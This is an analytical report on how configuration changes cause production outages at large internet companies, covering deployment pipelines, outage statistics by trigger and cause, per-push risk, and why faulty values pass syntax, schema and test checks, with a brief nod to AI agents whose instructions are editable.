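# Configuration changes as a cause of production outages, and what they imply for AI agents with editable instructions

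## What configuration is and how it reaches running systems

Configuration is the settings, rules and data that a running program reads to decide its behaviour. It is separate from the program's compiled code, so engineers can change it without building and releasing a new version. Examples include the limit on how much memory a service may use and the list of addresses that a firewall blocks. Large internet companies change such values thousands of times a day, and one wrong value can take a service down. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that misconfiguration contributed to 16% of Facebook's production incidents. AI agents, meaning language models that run in a loop and act through tools, similarly read instructions from text files that people can edit while the agent is in service, so lessons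 from configuration failures may apply to them too.

Zhang and colleagues describe a single setting, which they call a parameter, as having a name, usually a default value, and constraints on its legal values, such as a type or a range. The program reads the value from a file or a command line, parses it, stores it in a variable and uses it. In principle, the program also checks the value against the constraints before using it. This model covers runtime configuration, whose values can change after deployment without recompiling. Compile-time options are fixed when the program is built, so they cannot change in a service that is already handling users.

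The simplest kind of runtime configuration is the feature flag, an on/off setting that controls whether a program runs a particular piece of code. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022) found, across flag-management tools and earlier papers, that flags mostly take their value at run time. In *MobileConfig*, Guo, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) counted more than 26,000 parameters in Meta's largest phone app, and about two thirds of them were on/off values.

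Other parameters are limits and quantities. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang and colleagues, 2015) mentions the memory that a service reserves for caching and the number of writes it collects before writing to disk. Routing rules direct traffic. Facebook's automation changes configuration to move load between regions, and *Robotron* (Sung, Tie and colleagues) describes a system that turns engineers' network designs into settings for individual network devices. Access policies specify who is allowed through. Detection rules define what counts as abnormal, and at Facebook a companion set of rules specifies whom to page about it.

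Data files are the least obvious kind of configuration. Facebook sends machine learning models, some of them gigabytes in size, to its servers through its configuration system. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* treats the data set a system works with as separate from its configuration, while Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for other organisations' websites, treats data files as configuration. The broader definition suits the study of outages because a bad data file can make a program fail in the same way as a bad setting. Google's rules for changing configuration safely also cover new data sets.

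### From an edit to a running process

Tang and colleagues described in detail how a configuration value reaches running services at Facebook. Suppose an engineer wants a service to reserve more memory for its cache. She edits a short source program, which Facebook's central tool, Configerator, compiles into the plain data that the service will read. Her change then goes through automatic checks, a colleague's review and about ten minutes of trial on live servers. A queue named the Landing Strip then takes the change in turn and pushes it to the shared repository that holds the official copy, which is kept in git, a version control system.

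Tang and colleagues timed the rest:

- Committing the change to the repository takes about five seconds.
- A program that watches the repository needs about five more seconds to fetch the change and write it to Zeus, Facebook's distribution service.
- Zeus needs about four and a half seconds to carry it to hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents.

Zeus distributes changes quickly because many machines share the work. A leader records each change and pushes it to observers, possibly hundreds of them, which each hold a full copy of the data. Every server runs a small proxy connected to one randomly chosen observer. When the observer reports a new value, the proxy fetches it and saves it on the server's disk. If every other part of the chain fails, the service can still run using the saved value, though it may be out of date.

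Servers receive all changes in the same order, but not at the same time. For some seconds, part of the fleet runs with the old cache size and part with the new one, and Facebook relied on developers to make sure the two could coexist.

A code change goes through more steps before it reaches running systems. Google describes a lengthy process of small increments, reviews and tests, after which engineers still have to build the program and get it from the repository into production. Even at Facebook, which released new code several times a day in 2015, configuration changed thousands of times a day.

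Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) compares how the company released software and configuration changes. A new version of its software, a *binary push*, had to pass several gates before it could serve worldwide traffic. It went first to employees' traffic, then to free customers, then to growing percentages of everyone else. The team that owned the service defined in advance which measurements would indicate success and what to do if they looked wrong, and the system could revert a bad release automatically. A *configuration push*, which sends changed settings to running systems, went through separate software named Quicksilver, which reached 90% of servers within seconds and had none of those gates. Cloudflare published the comparison after two large outages in November and December 2025. In 2026, it reported that most of its internal configuration changes now go out in steps too.

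Facebook's process, as described in 2015, looks more careful than Cloudflare's because it includes review and a live trial, but it is less clear how many changes went through the trial. In *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, published by the engineering conference @Scale, a Meta engineer recalls that services got automatic trials only after their owners had enrolled them. The summary of another Meta talk at @Scale says that changes are pushed to all services in seconds by default, without the extensive testing that most services can do before they release a new version. The ten-minute trial was probably optional, and many changes may not have gone through it.

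### Why companies keep two paths

Engineers change systems through configuration mainly because it is fast. Google loosely defines configuration as a "human-computer interface for modifying system behavior", and its engineers use it when rebuilding and redeploying would take too long. Cloudflare's need for speed is even more pressing because its opponents adapt. It must constantly update its models for detecting automated traffic as bot operators learn to evade them, and the change that triggered its December outage was an attempt to get ahead of attackers who wanted to exploit a newly found flaw in React, a popular open source framework.

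New code reaches phones even more slowly, because Meta cannot upgrade an app on a user's device. Guo and colleagues found that about one in twenty installations of the company's largest Android app was more than 500 days old. A remote setting can still reach those phones. Configuration commits for Meta's apps outnumber code commits by about 15 to 1.

Experiments depend on the same channel. Guo and colleagues describe an invented developer, Alice, who is adding a new button to an app. She ships the code in an ordinary release with the flag off, so nobody sees the button. Then, from a web page, she turns it on for 0.01% of users and tries out colours and sizes on different groups. If the app crashes on an old version of Android, she turns the button off for those users only. After months of testing, she concludes that the button, which most users never saw, harms the business, and she deletes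 the code.

In an emergency, engineers often start by changing configuration. At Facebook, one change moves traffic away from a failing cluster or region, and another turns off features that use a lot of computing power. When Meta's data centres run short of capacity, a configuration change can turn off less essential features on phones, which lowers the load. According to Google, restoring an old setting usually ends an outage faster than writing a patch, and engineers can be more confident that it will work.

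The main argument against deploying configuration as slowly as code is that it would also slow down repairs. After its outages, Cloudflare accepted that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but judged it rarely necessary. Most changes are not emergencies, so the two positions are compatible as long as emergency changes still have a fast route.

In 2015, thousands of engineers at Facebook made thousands of configuration changes a day, and programs checked configuration trillions of times a day, according to the paper's abstract in the programme of SIGOPS's *25th ACM Symposium on Operating Systems Principles*. According to the later Meta account in @Scale, the company had more than a million servers and made several sets of changes per second at peak, including automated ones.

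### Terms for what goes wrong

Alice's way of working leaves her code on millions of devices, mostly unused, until a setting reaches it. Any mistake in it is a *latent defect*, a fault that does nothing until some input or setting triggers it. Cloudflare had one in November 2025, in a program that assumed its input file would always be valid and could not continue when the file was not.

The *trigger* is the event that sets off an outage. In Cloudflare's November outage, it was an automatic update to the data that its bot detection uses. The *root cause* is the underlying weakness that allowed the trigger to do harm, and identifying it takes judgement. For Cloudflare, it could be the program's failure to check its input or the practice of sending configuration to the whole network at once, and the company set out to fix both. Counts of outages by cause depend on how analysts classify them.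 Two analysts can agree on every fact of an outage and still file it differently, one under configuration because a configuration push triggered it and the other under code because of an underlying bug.

*Blast radius* means how much of a system, or how many users, one failure can affect. Cloudflare's December outage had a blast radius of 28% of the applications behind its network.

A *canary* is a small part of the system that receives a change first, so that any harm shows up there before the change spreads. The Meta engineer writing for @Scale describes a service on twelve machines. He applies a new value to machine three alone and compares its measurements with those of the other eleven. If machine three's measurements look worse, only a twelfth of the work has suffered, and he removes the new value so that the machine returns to the old one. Restoring the earlier version in this way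 is called a *rollback*.

A *staged rollout* applies a change to larger and larger parts of a system, with checks between the stages. Gatekeeper, Facebook's system for feature flags, typically turned a feature on for the engineers who built it, then for 1%, 10% and 100% of employees, then for 5% of users in one region, and then worldwide in similar steps. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) applies the method to code and configuration in the same way. Companies routinely staged their software releases, but they varied widely in whether they staged configuration changes.

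### Where configuration ends and code begins

The border between code, configuration and data is blurred, partly by design. Some programs accept configuration written in a full programming language. The Apache web server, for example, can run Lua scripts as part of its settings. Data can also contain code, since databases can store procedures that amount to whole applications.

In other systems, programming features enter the configuration gradually. Google's *Configuration Specifics* gives the example of a file that describes a virtual machine, to which someone adds a field named "count" to ask for several copies. The field is effectively a loop that another program has to interpret, not a property of the machine. After enough such additions, the plain data format becomes a programming language that nobody designed, with poor tools for checking it. Google recommends letting people write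 configuration in a proper language and using that to generate plain data for the running system. Facebook's Configerator works this way.

Even that arrangement leaves logic in the configuration. Facebook's engineers wrote a few hundred small tests in ordinary code, such as whether a user is an employee or what type of phone she has. They then used configuration to combine these tests into tens of thousands of Gatekeeper projects that control who sees what. Changing a combination changes what the site does for some users, much as a code edit would, but it needs no new build.

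For outages, the useful distinction is how a change reaches the running system. Configuration here means anything that can alter that system without a binary push, whether the file holds a single number, a gigabyte of model weights or a page of instructions.

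## How many outages follow configuration changes

Researchers counted computer operators' mistakes before anyone counted configuration changes separately. In 1985 Jim Gray of the computer maker Tandem studied failures of its machines and traced more of them to system administration, in which he included configuration, than to hardware or software. In 2003 David Oppenheimer and colleagues found that operator error was the largest single cause of failure in two of the three internet services they studied, and that configuration mistakes were the largest category of operator error.

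Later counts do not continue this series because analysts changed the categories. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) attributed only 4% of causes to human error, far below the rates researchers had reported about fifteen years earlier. But they counted configuration and upgrades separately, and more than half of the human errors they recorded involved one or the other. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, written for the Uptime Institute, which surveys data-centre operators, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) treat human error as a contributing factor, not a cause, and 92% of respondents said it had contributed at least a little to their outages. Some of what Gray classed as administration would therefore be classed as configuration today, so a chart from 1985 to 2026 would mostly show changes in the labels.

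### What sets outages off

Google's engineers write a *postmortem*, an account of an incident, its causes and the fixes, after each significant incident. They use a standard template that records the trigger and the root cause separately. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* lists the most common triggers in a sample of thousands of these postmortems from 2010 to 2017:

| Trigger | Share of outages |
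|---|---|
| Binary push | 37% |
| Configuration push | 31% |
| Users behaving differently | 9% |
| Pipelines that process data | 6% |
| Changes at a service provider | 5% |
| Gradual decay in performance | 5% |
| Managing capacity | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

Configuration pushes were the second most common trigger, six percentage points behind releases of new code, so this table does not show that configuration is the leading cause of outages. They were still a major trigger, since the next one on the list accounts for only 9%. Google presents these triggers as the top eight, yet their shares add up to exactly 100%, so the company may have left outages with rarer triggers out of the total. In that case, configuration's true share was a little lower.

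Google's list of root causes has no category for configuration. Software accounts for 41% of outages, failures in the development process for 20%, complex system behaviours for 17%, deployment planning for 7% and network failure for 3%, which leaves 12% for everything else. Configuration pushes triggered 31% of outages. If the lists of triggers and root causes describe the same outages, and each outage has one root cause, then at least 19% of all outages had a configuration push as their trigger and one of these five categories as their root cause.

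That can happen because the configuration push is only the trigger. The outage's root cause might be classified as software, if the program accepted an absurd value, or as deployment planning, if the value went to every server at once. Google did not publish which root causes went with which triggers, so outsiders cannot tell which classification its engineers usually chose.

Google also did not define a configuration push for this table, so it is unclear whether turning on a feature flag counts as one. A reader commented on Surfing Complexity's *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021) that if it does, a bug in new code behind the flag will look like a configuration problem. If the invented developer Alice caused an outage by turning on the button she had shipped weeks earlier, it would count as a configuration outage even if the fault was entirely in her code.

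Company rules can also increase the number of changes counted as configuration. Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (the practice of having software engineers run services), describes how developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" when an operations team sets up reviews to slow down launches. The work and its risks stay much the same, but an analyst who counts outage triggers will find fewer code releases and more configuration changes.

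The same chapter contains the often-repeated statistic that roughly 70% of outages are due to changes in a live system, but it gives no data or method for the figure. Binary and configuration pushes add up to a similar 68% in the postmortem table, but Google does not connect the two numbers. The chapter also counts a new type of user traffic as a change, and adding the table's 9% for user behaviour brings the total to 77%. The 70% is best read as an experienced engineer's round estimate for changes of every kind, so it cannot support a claim about configuration in particular.

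Facebook has indirect evidence of the same sort. In *Fail at Scale*, Maurer plotted when the company's services missed their internal reliability goals badly enough to raise an alert. These incidents were substantially rarer on Saturdays and Sundays, although traffic stayed steady through the week. The only two weeks without an incident in six months were the week of Christmas and the week in which employees were expected to write reviews of their colleagues.

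Maurer thinks the site is more reliable when engineers are too busy or away to change it. This is reasonable up to a point, because machines still fail and users still arrive at weekends while engineers' work on the system nearly stops. But that work includes code releases and manual repairs as well as configuration changes. Most of the incidents were also too small for users to notice. Maurer lists rapidly deployed configuration changes first among three easy ways to cause an incident, but does not count how many incidents they caused.

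Facebook's direct figure for configuration is about half of Google's. Facebook's engineers examined high-impact incidents over three months and related 16% of them to configuration, according to *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, part of a Continuous Delivery 2.0 series that summarises the 2015 paper on Configerator. Zhang and colleagues cite 16% of production incidents, which is probably the same number without the restriction to high-impact incidents. The engineers sorted the errors into three types: plain mistakes such as a mistyped value, subtler mistakes that did harm only under load or in unusual conditions, and valid changes that exposed a bug in the code. The configuration was correct in the third type, so classifying incidents by root cause would have given a figure below 16%.

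The data cover only three months at one company, which had already built checks that stopped some bad changes before they caused incidents. According to @Scale, Meta's engineers later noticed configuration changes triggering larger incidents more often and doubled the coverage of their automatic canary tests, after which configuration's share of large incidents trended downwards. A company's percentage therefore depends on how well it guards configuration compared with everything else, and other companies should not expect to match either 16% or 31%.

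### What analysts name as the cause

Other datasets record causes, but most mix the trigger with the underlying weakness. Gunawi and colleagues used only public sources. For each of 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's cloud, they searched the web for outages in every month from January 2009 to December 2015 and read the first thirty results. They found 1,247 news stories and company reports about 597 unplanned outages. At least four of them checked the labels on each outage.

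No public source gave a cause for 355 of the 597 outages (59%). Upgrades were the most common cause among the other 242, with 54 outages, followed by network problems (52), bugs (51), configuration (34) and excess load (31). Gunawi and colleagues give configuration's share as 10%, but that is its share of the 340 cause labels they assigned, and one outage can have several labels. Configuration was involved in 14% of the 242 outages with a known cause, and upgrades in 22%.

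Twenty outages separate first place from fourth, and 355 have no known cause, so the true order could easily be different. When a company blamed "a configuration problem", the researchers recorded only configuration, even though a bug might have corrupted the file. They recorded a bug only when the source explicitly mentioned one, and they say the true share of bugs may be higher. The upgrade label covers hardware and even a power substation as well as binary pushes, but that breadth doesn't show that configuration belongs in first place.

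Operators themselves put configuration much higher. Donnellan and colleagues surveyed more than 450 data-centre operators in February and March 2026 about outages over the previous three years. Those who had experienced serious network outages could choose up to three common root causes from a list. Configuration or change management failures were the most common choice, at 41%, ahead of outside network providers and hardware failures, both at 34%, and software or firmware (the software built into devices) errors, at 29%.

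The 41% was nine points lower than a year earlier. Only 122 people answered the question, so even if they were a random sample of operators, the margin of error on this year's figure alone would be about nine points either way. The survey is too small to establish whether the share really fell. Donnellan and colleagues suggest that other causes, such as hardware failures, may have grown relative to configuration, which would lower configuration's share without making configuration changes any safer.

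For outages of IT systems and software, 53% of the 74 respondents chose software or firmware faults and 51% chose configuration and change management, a difference of one person (39 against 38). Configuration had led this list in previous years, and the report treats the reversal as a sign that risk is moving from operators' errors to faults in the software itself. A difference of one person is far too small to show a shift in the industry.

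"Configuration/change management" also covers more than configuration pushes. An operator who botched the replacement of a network switch, or released new software without following the procedure, could reasonably choose it. The survey's question about outages at outside providers combined software and configuration errors in a single answer, which 54% of 59 respondents chose, so that figure doesn't separate the two.

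Power was the primary cause of the most recent serious outage at 45% of the data centres in Uptime's 2025 survey, down from 54% the year before. Hardware caused 2% of the outages in Google's postmortems, which do not list power at all. These findings are compatible because Google spreads its services over many data centres so that losing one need not stop them, while the operators who answer Uptime's survey are often responsible for the building itself. Someone who runs a single data centre should worry about the electricity supply first, even if statistics from large internet companies suggest otherwise.

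Configuration seems to cause a fairly similar share of incidents in generative AI services as in older services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to large language models. Its analysis of causes included only severe incidents with a detailed explanation on file. Infrastructure problems such as worn-out processors caused 27.2% of these, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' own misuse 14.1% and operating errors 12.7%.

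Less of the 24.5% concerns changes than the label suggests:

- Misconfiguration, 13.1%, covers wrong settings that people usually entered by mistake. In one case engineers set up far fewer copies of a model than the service needed during maintenance.
- Configuration updates, 6.4%, are changes to one component's settings that made it incompatible with another.
- Missing settings and gaps, 5.0%, include fixed limits that a sudden surge in traffic exceeded.

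An incident of the last kind can happen without anyone pushing a change. For example, a timeout can become too short a year after an engineer sets it because there are more users. The share of these incidents that followed a configuration change is therefore between 6.4%, if only the updates count, and 19.5%, if every misconfiguration arrived as a new change. Chen and colleagues also classified expired credentials as operating errors, but another analyst might well count them as configuration problems.

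Microsoft's policy was to withhold the number of incidents, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three-point difference between configuration and code bugs is meaningful. Two researchers labelled the incidents independently and reached an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But they could give each incident only one cause, and chose the most prominent when several fitted.

### Outages with several causes

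That last rule, like all of these tables, is open to the objection that a complex system rarely fails for a single reason. A large outage usually needs several conditions at once, such as a wrong value, a program that cannot cope with it, and a system that lets the failure spread. Without any one of them, the outage would not have happened or would have been small. Which condition gets called "the" root cause then depends on where the analyst stopped investigating. Donnellan and colleagues accept this about their own subject, giving the example of a misconfigured update, which could stem from a software defect, an incorrect change or a failed test.

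A public outage can fit several categories of cause. Microsoft's Azure cloud failed in 2014 during an upgrade, when an operator mistakenly applied the upgrade's configuration change across the entire infrastructure. The change exposed a bug in the servers that handle requests for stored files. Gunawi and colleagues labeled this outage as upgrade, configuration, human error and bug, and an analyst limited to one label could have defended any of the four.

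Configuration often appears in such combinations. Of the 34 outages with a configuration label, 13 also had a bug, 12 involved excess load, 9 a human mistake, 7 a network fault and 7 an upgrade, so the average configuration outage had more than one other recorded cause. Amazon had one of these outages when a misconfiguration in its storage service combined with a flood of traffic from storage servers trying to copy their data elsewhere, and deciding which of the two was the real cause would not help prevent another outage.

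A trigger is the event that set an outage off, not an explanation of the outage, so people who disagree about the root cause can often agree on the trigger. People with different opinions of Azure's software, for example, can agree that the trouble began when an operator applied a change everywhere. Identifying triggers also shows where a safeguard could act. Engineers can test a change, roll it out more slowly or reverse it without a full list of the system's latent defects, which they will never have.

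Facebook's engineers relied on this during outages. A plain log of recent changes was little use because there were so many. Maurer describes a tool that, when a request failed, listed the recently changed configuration values that the request had read. Engineers could then restore the old value before working out why the new one had done harm.

Counting outages by trigger also has limits. Google's list of triggers includes performance decay and capacity management, which are slow processes, so it takes some judgement to treat them as events. A commenter on Surfing Complexity raises a harder problem. Some changes only make a system vulnerable, and the failure appears several changes later. The outage is then counted under whichever harmless change came last, instead of the one that made the system vulnerable.

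Triggers are still the right thing to count when estimating how many outages follow configuration changes, so Google's table is the most useful of the datasets despite its age and missing definitions. The other datasets count outages in which something was wrong with the configuration. That number can differ from the number of outages that follow a change, because a valid change can expose a bug and an old setting can fail without any change.

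### The risk of a single push

Even a perfect count of triggers would not show whether configuration pushes are dangerous, because companies make so many that they would precede many outages even if each push were fairly safe. The Surfing Complexity blogger calls this possibility a base rate illusion. Configuration changes may appear in more incidents than code changes simply because they are more common.

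Google's figures allow a simple calculation. Suppose that in some period there were *O* outages and *B* binary pushes, and that configuration pushes were *k* times as frequent as binary pushes, so that there were *kB* of them. The chance that a given binary push triggered an outage was 0.37*O*/*B*. For a configuration push it was 0.31*O*/(*kB*). Dividing the second by the first cancels *O* and *B* and leaves the relative risk of a configuration push:

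(0.31 / 0.37) / *k* ≈ 0.84 / *k*

In an example with invented round numbers, there are 1,000 outages, 10,000 binary pushes and 100,000 configuration pushes, so *k* is 10. Binary pushes trigger 370 of the outages, or one for every 27 pushes, and configuration pushes trigger 310, or one for every 323. The two kinds of change cause similar numbers of outages, but each configuration push carries about a twelfth of the risk of a binary push.

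Google has not published *k*, so every value below is illustrative:

| *k* | Relative risk of a configuration push | Where such a ratio might come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | Equal numbers of both kinds of push |
| 2 | 0.42 | Two configuration pushes for each release |
| 10 | 0.08 | The invented example above |
| 15 | 0.06 | Commits for Meta's phone apps |
| 167 | 0.005 | 1,000 configuration changes and 6 releases a day |

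The last row is a cautious version of Facebook's situation in 2015, when it made thousands of configuration changes a day. According to *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, the company released front-end and back-end code three times a day each. Applying Facebook's ratio to Google's outages gives only a rough estimate, but it shows how much the answer depends on *k*. The two risks would be equal only if *k* were 0.84, meaning that Google pushed configuration less often than it released code, which is very unlikely for a company of its kind. The average configuration push at Google was probably safer than the average binary push, perhaps by a wide margin.

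Part of that margin comes from the choice of unit. One release bundles the work of many engineers, while a configuration push may alter a single number. If each of Facebook's six daily releases had contained 100 code changes, there would have been 600 code changes a day against 1,000 configuration changes. That would lower *k* from 167 to about 1.7 and raise the relative risk from 0.005 to about 0.5. Configuration would still look safer, but by a factor of about two instead of two hundred. Neither unit is obviously correct. Risk per change is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to worry about her own change, and risk per push to someone who schedules releases.

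The Surfing Complexity blogger rejects the base rate explanation and thinks configuration changes really are dangerous. His strongest reason is that companies put more engineering effort into releasing code safely than configuration. Spinnaker, Netflix's deployment tool, could roll out code region by region well before it could do the same for configuration. When the business software company Salesforce had a large outage in 2021, its automated pipelines already staggered changes for many systems, but staff still had to stagger them by hand for the system that failed, which translates web names into network addresses. He also suspects that configuration is harder to test than code and, less confidently, that it tends to apply everywhere at once.

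These reasons are compatible with a low risk per push because they concern how much damage a bad change does once it gets out. Most configuration pushes are probably trivial, such as a routine traffic adjustment or a flag that goes from 1% of users to 2%, and thousands of harmless pushes lower the average risk. A rare push can still stop a whole service. Neither the calculation nor any dataset here weights outages by cost or by the number of people affected.

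The closest measure of severity is how long outages lasted. Gunawi and colleagues had durations for 69% of their outages, and those caused by configuration had a lower median downtime than those caused by bugs or upgrades. This is some evidence against the idea that configuration outages are unusually bad, but it is limited because a short outage can still affect everyone.

When each push carries a low risk, safeguards also add more delay for every bad change they could catch. In the invented example, more than 300 harmless configuration pushes go out for every one that triggers an outage. A check that adds ten minutes to each push therefore adds over fifty hours of waiting for every bad change it could catch. Whether that delay is justified depends on how much damage the outages do, which none of these figures measure.

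### Whether configuration leads code

Where a dataset has separate figures for configuration and code, they compare as follows:

| Source | What it counts | Configuration | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Triggers of outages, 2010–2017 | 31% | 37% (binary pushes) |
| Gunawi and colleagues | Public outages with a known cause, 2009–2015 | 14% | 21% (bugs) |
| Donnellan and colleagues | Operators naming it as a cause of network outages, 2026 | 41% | 29% (software and firmware) |
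| Donnellan and colleagues | Operators naming it as a cause of IT-system outages, 2026 | 51% | 53% (software and firmware) |
| Chen and colleagues | Severe incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, 2020–2024 | 24.5% | 21.5% (bugs) |

Configuration causes fewer outages than code in three rows and more in two, so it isn't generally the bigger cause. Its clearest lead is in networks, which makes sense because most organisations buy their network equipment and never touch its code, so nearly everything they change about a network is configuration. Configuration also leads by three points in Microsoft's services, but the number of incidents is undisclosed and each was assigned only one cause.

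The percentages in different rows are not comparable. An operator who could choose three causes will name configuration more often than a researcher who could record only one, and this probably explains more of the gap between 51% and 14% than any difference between the systems does.

People probably still believe the claim because of the outages they remember. Several of the most famous, including those involving Facebook in 2021, the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025, began with a configuration or data push, and the Surfing Complexity blogger concedes that people may forget the write-ups in which configuration played no part. The weaker claim is well supported. Of the Google outages that followed a code or configuration push, 46% followed a configuration push, so a company that stages its code releases but not its configuration changes leaves nearly half of that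 problem unaddressed.

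## How a bad configuration change passes the checks

Many of the checks that companies run on configuration changes examine only the changed value, which is enough when the value itself is wrong. But a legal value can still do harm in the system that uses it, and even a correct one can make the program run code that contains a bug.

Engineers have three main ways to check a change before it goes out. A syntax check shows whether a program can parse the file, so it catches errors such as a missing bracket. A schema check compares each value with written rules, such as "a whole number between 1 and 100". A test runs the program, or part of it, with the new value and compares the result with what the engineers expected.

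| Failure | Syntax check | Schema check | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Catches a malformed file, but not a wrong number | Catches it if someone wrote the rule | Catches it if the test uses the setting |
| Legal but harmful value | Misses it | Misses it unless someone adds a stricter rule | Catches it if the test recreates the harmful conditions |
| Correct value that reaches a latent defect | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the test runs the defective code with that value |

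### Wrong values

Some mistakes are visible in the value itself. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) gives examples from widely used server software. Users had entered 0.05 where the program needed a whole number, left a stray space after a value, or named a file that did not exist.

A syntax check accepts all of these, because each is ordinary text in a well-formed file. A schema check rejects the 0.05, but only if someone has declared that the setting takes whole numbers. Large programs have hundreds or thousands of settings, and writing a rule for each one is tedious. Software also sometimes hides the mistake by replacing an invalid value with the default, so the service runs with a value that nobody chose for it (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World*).

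The missing file is harder for a schema to catch, because whether a path is right depends on the machine. Xu and colleagues built a tool, PCheck, that tries out settings on the machine where the program will run, and applied it to 830 configuration files that users had posted on mailing lists and forums. It found 282 errors, 188 of which it caught only because it took the machine into account. In The Morning Paper's summary of the research, *Early detection of configuration errors to reduce failure damage*, the blogger doubts that these were all true errors, since a file that fails on the researchers' machine may have worked on its owner's. Xu and colleagues also think that likely. The 282 is therefore a poor estimate of how many real systems were misconfigured, but the 188 are good examples of values that no rule about format would reject.

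Researchers disagree about how often obvious mistakes cause outages. Xu and colleagues cite Facebook's finding that 42% of the configuration errors behind its high-impact incidents were obvious ones, such as typos. In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) say that trivial mistakes rarely cause outages, because companies now review and validate changes. They draw on experience with hundreds of incidents but give no count.

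Both could be right if companies differ in how well they catch typos. The Morning Paper's *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* summarises a study of 112 severe incidents at Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2018, few of which came from wrong entries in configuration files. The researchers partly credited Microsoft's tools. However, the study covered only incidents whose root cause was a software bug, so it may have missed others that Microsoft classed as configuration errors.

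### Legal but harmful values

Liu and colleagues describe a program that ran out of memory while loading a large data set because someone had set its memory limit very low. The value was legal and might have been sensible for a smaller data set. Timeouts that are too short under heavy load cause similar trouble. A schema can't catch these errors with a fixed range of allowed values, because the right value depends on the workload. A test with a small data set would also miss the memory problem.

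*Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020) uses the term "specious configuration" for valid settings that make a system unexpectedly slow. PCheck cannot detect these either, because it looks for explicit errors and a slow program may never report one.

Some bad values pass the checks because nobody wrote a rule against them. Sun and colleagues give the example of HBase, a distributed database, in which someone raised a setting from 0.1 to 2. The setting affects how many handlers serve requests, and it should be between 0 and 1. That version of HBase didn't enforce the range, so it accepted the 2 and ran slowly with the wrong number of handlers. One line in a schema would have caught this mistake, whereas catching the low memory limit requires a realistic test.

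Settings can also be valid individually but fail in combination. If one server encrypts its messages and another expects plain text, they cannot communicate, but a check that examines one file at a time will pass both settings.

### Correct values that reach a latent defect

Hadoop, an open-source system for storing and processing large amounts of data, has a setting that controls whether it checks that callers are authorised to do what they ask. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which someone turned this setting on. Both values are legal, and on is usually safer. But the change made Hadoop run code that it had previously skipped, and that code did not recognise requests to refresh a queue of waiting calls. The problem appeared only when someone tried to refresh the queue.

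Nothing was wrong with the value, so no rule about it could have prevented this failure. Sun and colleagues think the root causes of configuration failures are often in the program, and that checks on values alone will hardly ever find them.

Sun and colleagues propose reusing the tests that developers already have. Software tests usually run with default settings or with values written into the test. They converted existing tests from five cloud systems into 7,974 new ones that use the live system's settings, including any change about to go out. The new tests detected 96.9% of 64 real failures caused by configuration.

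The tests that caught these failures came from the same software versions in which users had reported them, so developers already had tests that could have found most of the failures. They had not run those tests with the values used in production. The five systems are mature projects with many tests, so the detection rate would probably be lower for software with fewer tests.

Research on misconfiguration often leaves out failures in which a valid value triggers a bug. Liu and colleagues started from 168,054 user reports and kept 772 that users had resolved by changing the configuration. They deliberately excluded bugs triggered by valid values, which makes sense in a study of users' mistakes. But their four root causes are broken constraints, unavailable resources, incompatible components and misunderstood settings, and none describes the Hadoop failure.

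### Settings that matter only when something else fails

Many programs read a setting only when they need it, so a wrong value can sit in the file for months without any effect. Xu and colleagues call this a latent configuration error. Such errors are especially dangerous in settings that control how a system handles failure, because a healthy system does not use those settings.

HDFS, Hadoop's file system, can automatically switch to another server when its main one fails. The switch depends on a time limit and the location of a key file, and the version that Xu and colleagues studied did not check either setting at startup. A typo in the time limit has no effect until the main server fails. HDFS then cannot read the value as a number and abandons the switch, which makes the whole file system unavailable.

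Someone gave Squid, a program that relays web traffic, the wrong location for a helper program. Squid used the helper only when it started a new log file, so the mistake surfaced after days of normal running. It then kept the processor busy for more than seven hours. Diagnosing it took 48 hours and 26 rounds of conversation, during which developers produced two incorrect patches. The final patch made Squid check at startup that the helper program existed, but not that Squid had permission to run it.

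To estimate the damage from latent errors, Xu and colleagues used customers' problem reports from a large storage company, which they had to keep anonymous. Latent errors made up 47.6% of the configuration problems but 75% of the high-severity ones. If *h* is the share of all these problems that were severe, the chance that a latent error was severe is 0.75*h*/0.476. For an error that showed up at startup it is 0.25*h*/0.524. Dividing the first by the second cancels *h*:

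(0.75 / 0.476) / (0.25 / 0.524) ≈ 3.3

A latent error was therefore about 3.3 times as likely to be severe. The true gap may be wider, because customers probably fix many startup errors without reporting them. But the figures come from one company, and Xu and colleagues do not give the number of reports.

The researchers also read the source code of six widely used systems (HDFS, YARN, HBase, Apache, MySQL and Squid) and examined 182 settings related to reliability. For 107 of these, the program had no dedicated code to check the value at startup. A wrong value will still fail immediately if the program uses it at startup, but 43 settings were not used then. Overall, 37 of the 182 settings, or 20%, could hold an error that would stay hidden until later. The researchers confirmed each case by planting an error and then causing an emergency in which the program needed the setting, for example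 by killing HDFS's main server. They chose settings where errors were likely to stay hidden, so the 20% does not apply to settings in general.

PCheck finds these errors at startup, before an emergency exposes them. It copies the instructions that will eventually use a setting and replaces any steps that have side effects with harmless ones. For example, instead of opening a file, it checks whether the program could open it. It then runs the copies before the program starts serving users. Running them took less than a second on every system tested.

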